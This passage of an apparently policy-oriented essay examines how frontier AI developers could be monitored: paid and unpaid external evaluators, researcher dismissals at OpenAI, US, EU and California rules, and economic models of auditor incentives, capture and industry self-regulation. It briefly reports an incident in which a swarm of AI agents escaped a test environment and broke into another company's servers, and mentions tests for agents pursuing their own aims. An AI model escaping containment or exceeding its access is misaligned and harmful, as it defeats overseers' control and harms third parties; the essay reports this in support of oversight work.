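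Money is less of a problem with METR, which took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Doing the same at twelve developers would take more than six person-years of work, so a team of about seven could do it every year. But the team would cover only one question about each developer, and few people have the skills to do this work.

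Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, about four times what the nuclear institute spent in 2010 on inspecting a whole industry. Accenture is also a large customer, with the biggest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic accepts that shared or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet. It also says there are no standards for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

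Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release, which is more than it and Anthropic allowed each other in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may matter more than a redaction if it means a report comes out only after the model has gone on sale.

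METR now works at both companies, and in a trial in February and March 2026 it assessed four developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might pursue aims of their own. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The trial is the nearest thing yet to a central monitor made up of independent evaluators. But participation was voluntary, and the three developers that later got failing grades from the Future of Life Institute did not take part.

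Better access won't help much if the tests are poor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on staff who will talk openly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

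The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

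Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to enforce rules about secrets, and an employee might break them while trying to make its models safer. The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly. If so, the new assessors could learn less even with all the access OpenAI has promised, because staff would be careful about what they said.

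### What governments can demand

A government can monitor developers without their consent, though the American scheme began as a voluntary one. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

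No rival or auditor could have kept a developer's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. The weakness of the American scheme is its secrecy. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The public therefore can't judge whether the government catches dangerous models, delays harmless ones or favors some companies.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to creating a central monitor, because it covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, whether American, Chinese or French. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a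 model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to withdraw a model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

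Whether fines deter violations depends heavily on their size. In the earlier example of a race, Alder gained $300 million by breaking an agreement to delay its launch. If Alder had a turnover of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of having to pay was above 50 percent. California's fine wouldn't deter Alder even if the state caught every violation.

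### Paying auditors who find nothing

A monitor also needs an incentive to be thorough. Paying auditors for each careless developer they catch can fail to provide one, as Bova et al. (2024) show in *Both eyes open*. In their model, developers must work with an auditor, and each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods. A thorough auditor catches 60 percent of careless developers and a cursory one catches none. The government can't tell which auditors are thorough, but developers can, and they decide how careful to be after seeing which kind they have.

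If developers take care only when their auditor is thorough, a thorough auditor has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. Auditors then stop investing in good methods, and developers go back to being careless.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back if the government discovers that an auditor missed a careless developer. The table uses their formulas to show what the auditor has left when the payment is 1.2 and a thorough audit costs 1 more than a cursory one.

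| How developers behave | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: cursory auditor | Paid unless it misses: thorough auditor | Paid unless it misses: cursory auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

An auditor always does better by being cursory under the bounty, but under the other scheme it does better by being thorough when that changes how developers behave. Once developers are habitually careful, however, a cursory auditor earns more under this scheme too, so auditors grow complacent and some developers become careless again.

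Mixing the two schemes works badly. Bova et al. find that the benefits disappear if a fifth of the money goes into bounties. This is probably because four-fifths of 1.2 is 0.96, which no longer covers the extra cost of a thorough audit.

Most of the results assume 50 developers and 50 auditors. Paying auditors this way reduces risk less when there are only ten developers, although having only ten auditors makes no difference. This suggests that the scheme would be less reliable for today's small group of leading developers. It doesn't establish a size threshold for AI, because the number of developers in the model affects only how they learn from one another's success.

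The scheme also needs someone to find what the auditors missed. Bova et al. say the government would need to keep watching for AI incidents itself, so hiring auditors wouldn't remove the need for expert officials. When a developer pays its own evaluator, as Anthropic pays Accenture, the developer decides whether the evaluator faces any consequences for missing a fault.

### Rules that punish harmless risks

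A strict monitor can also do harm by slowing work that was worth the risk. Bova et al. build on a model of a race in which a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The developers would do better as a group by being careful when r is above 1 − 1/s, but without outside pressure they choose to be careful only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

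If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, a monitor can make everyone better off by enforcing care. Below 33 percent, enforcement only slows useful work. Bova et al. find that a government regulator that detects carelessness as well as the thorough auditors do would stop all of it between the two limits, but would also punish a lot of worthwhile risk-taking below 33 percent. Auditors who lose their payment when they miss something punish less of it, because they stop investing in thorough audits where those audits don't change developers' behaviour.

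These percentages are far too high to guide policy on serious AI accidents. If carelessness made developers four times as fast, a 70 percent chance of disaster would be worth taking in the basic model, because the model includes only the developer's own losses. When Bova et al. add large harms to other people, over-regulation stops being an important concern. The case for leniency is therefore much stronger for a chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong than for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

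Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose punishing only developers that break a promise. In their model, an agreement takes effect only if two developers both promise to be careful. A developer that refuses may take risks without penalty, but its rival is then free to do the same. If one breaks the agreement, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down. A developer that punishes its rival also slows itself, so some keep their promises but never punish, which is second-order free riding again.

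Han and colleagues find that promises backed by penalties produce more care than penalties alone where care is worthwhile, without suppressing useful risk-taking. Promises without penalties aren't enough. Either a peer or an institution can impose the penalties, so the model doesn't require a central monitor.

But it has only two developers. If an agreement among twelve also needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would release the other eleven. Han and colleagues also report that in earlier work on the same race, adding participants removed the range of risks in which developers are careful voluntarily. A larger group would therefore rely more on penalties, but getting everyone to accept them would be harder. Bova et al. suggest that auditors could enforce such promises, but warn that developers making them have no reason to consider harm to outsiders, so governments would still have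 to set standards.

A monitor could also limit the burden by concentrating on a few developers. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) studies races in which some participants have many more connections than others. Participants copy the successful participants they are connected to, so the best connected have the most influence. Private and common interests conflict much less in such networks than when everyone has a similar number of connections, and intervening with a minority of participants can change how the rest behave.

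In AI this would probably mean starting with developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose practices others are most likely to copy. To protect against theft, a monitor would instead start with the developer whose security is weakest, even if that developer has little influence. A monitor with a small staff might have to choose which problem to address first.

### Capture and shared blind spots

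Regulators sometimes come to serve the firms they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because the people qualified to inspect an AI developer have often worked for one or hope to, and may share its view of which risks matter. Bova et al. don't model capture, but they warn that a captured monitor may be worse than none, because its approval reassures people who would otherwise have acted.

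They think capture is less likely with many auditors, since a developer would have to win over most of the auditors it might work with. Having many auditors only helps if the developer can't choose among them. When accounting firms chose their own reviewers, most of the firms that got bad reviews looked for a different reviewer.

Even an honest single monitor can also miss the same fault in every developer's models. Suppose all twelve developers' models share a new kind of fault, and each monitor has a 20 percent chance of using methods that can't detect it. If one body checks all twelve, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody finds the fault. If three monitors with unrelated methods each check some of the developers and share what they find, the chance falls to 0.8 percent. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because evaluators borrow one another's tests.

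Bova et al. mention the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis as a case in which new risks went largely unnoticed. OpenAI's use of four assessors offers some protection against missing risks if their scopes overlap, but if each examines a different danger, only one assessor is checking for each.

### Would developers create a monitor themselves?

Theory suggests that some firms would create a monitor, but not that all would join. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players decide whether to join an institution that penalises members who don't contribute to a common pot. Those who want to join must then all agree to set it up. Anyone who stays out escapes its penalties but still gets a share of the pot.

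Suppose each of four players has 20 tokens, and every token put in the pot gives each player 0.4 of a token. With no institution, nobody contributes and each keeps 20. If two players formed an institution and contributed everything, they would get only 16 each, so two players wouldn't form one. If three did so, they would get 24 each and the outsider would get 44. The outsider wouldn't join, because its payoff would fall to 32. None of the three would leave either, because the other two would then abandon the institution and the leaver would be back to 20. An institution of three is therefore an equilibrium.

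By the same calculation, three of twelve players could still form an institution while the other nine benefited without joining. The larger group would still have a monitor, but it would cover a quarter of the players instead of three-quarters.

In the experiment, players often created institutions, which increased both cooperation and earnings. But contrary to the theory, they were unwilling to create one when some players would free ride, which Kosfeld and colleagues attribute to a sense of fairness. This sense of fairness helps a small group because a player who stays out may get nothing, but it could be a serious obstacle in a large group, where full participation is much less likely, as in the earlier example of matching security.

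AI developers have so far been willing to join safety initiatives that don't include all their competitors. Six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and six signed the White House Accord on safety controls and audits. Neither commitment puts members at much of a disadvantage to outsiders, so developers might insist that more competitors join before they accept inspections that could delay a launch.

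A central body also has to get its members to keep paying. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) let people choose between two ways of punishing free riders. Under peer punishment, they pay to punish a particular person after seeing what that person did. Under pool punishment, they pay in advance for something like a police force, even if there turns out to be nobody to punish.

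Most people chose the pool when it also punished those who contributed to the common project but not to the pool itself. This kept members paying, and so dealt with the second-order free riding that weakens punishment by peers. DeAngelo and Gee's students almost never funded their shared monitoring scheme, which had no such penalty. A developers' body might therefore last longer if it could penalise members who withheld their fees or failed to lend it inspectors, though it couldn't penalise developers that never joined.

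### An industry body with a regulator behind it

A government can reach firms that stay outside an industry's own monitoring body, and its presence can also make that body stricter. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models this for American financial firms, whose industry bodies investigate members suspected of cheating customers. The body in the model serves its members' interests, so it investigates less often than customers would like. Lax enforcement lets firms that otherwise compete keep more of the profit.

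If a government agency can step in, the industry body investigates more, but only enough to keep the agency from taking over. Suppose developers want their own body to inspect 10 percent of new models, while the public wants 40 percent. If the agency would take over whenever the figure fell below 25 percent, the body would inspect 25 percent. If budget cuts lowered that threshold to 15 percent, the body would inspect 15 percent.

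The agency inspects nothing in either case, so someone judging it by its record would think the cuts had made no difference. The 25 percent is also less than the public wants, because the agency has to consider the cost of doing the work itself. If a government could inspect models cheaply, it would get stricter self-regulation without inspecting any.

This fits the nuclear industry fairly well, where a regulator that could close plants backed the operators' own institute. It is less clear that it fits AI. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, firms cheat their customers, who can take that risk into account when they choose a firm, whereas an AI accident may hurt people who never dealt with the developer. The threat also has to be clear. The EU's powers are set out in law, but the Commission has had them only since August. The American government has shown that it will act, but developers can't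 aim for its standard unless it tells them what that standard is.

Rivals could still be useful in a combined system. Under the payment scheme that Bova et al. recommend, somebody has to find the faults that auditors miss, and developers can already test one another's released models without special access. Suppose that rivals retest a quarter of the models an auditor has passed and find 60 percent of the serious faults in that quarter. Each serious fault the auditor missed then has a 15 percent chance of being found. If the auditor could save $200,000 by doing a cursory audit that missed such a fault, the risk of losing a fee of more than about $1.3 million would deter it.

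For twelve developers with one model each, this would take only three retests a round, compared with 132 if every developer tested every other developer's model. The government would have to choose which models to retest, so that developers couldn't target the rival they most wanted to embarrass. It would also have to confirm any fault a developer reported before taking back an auditor's fee.
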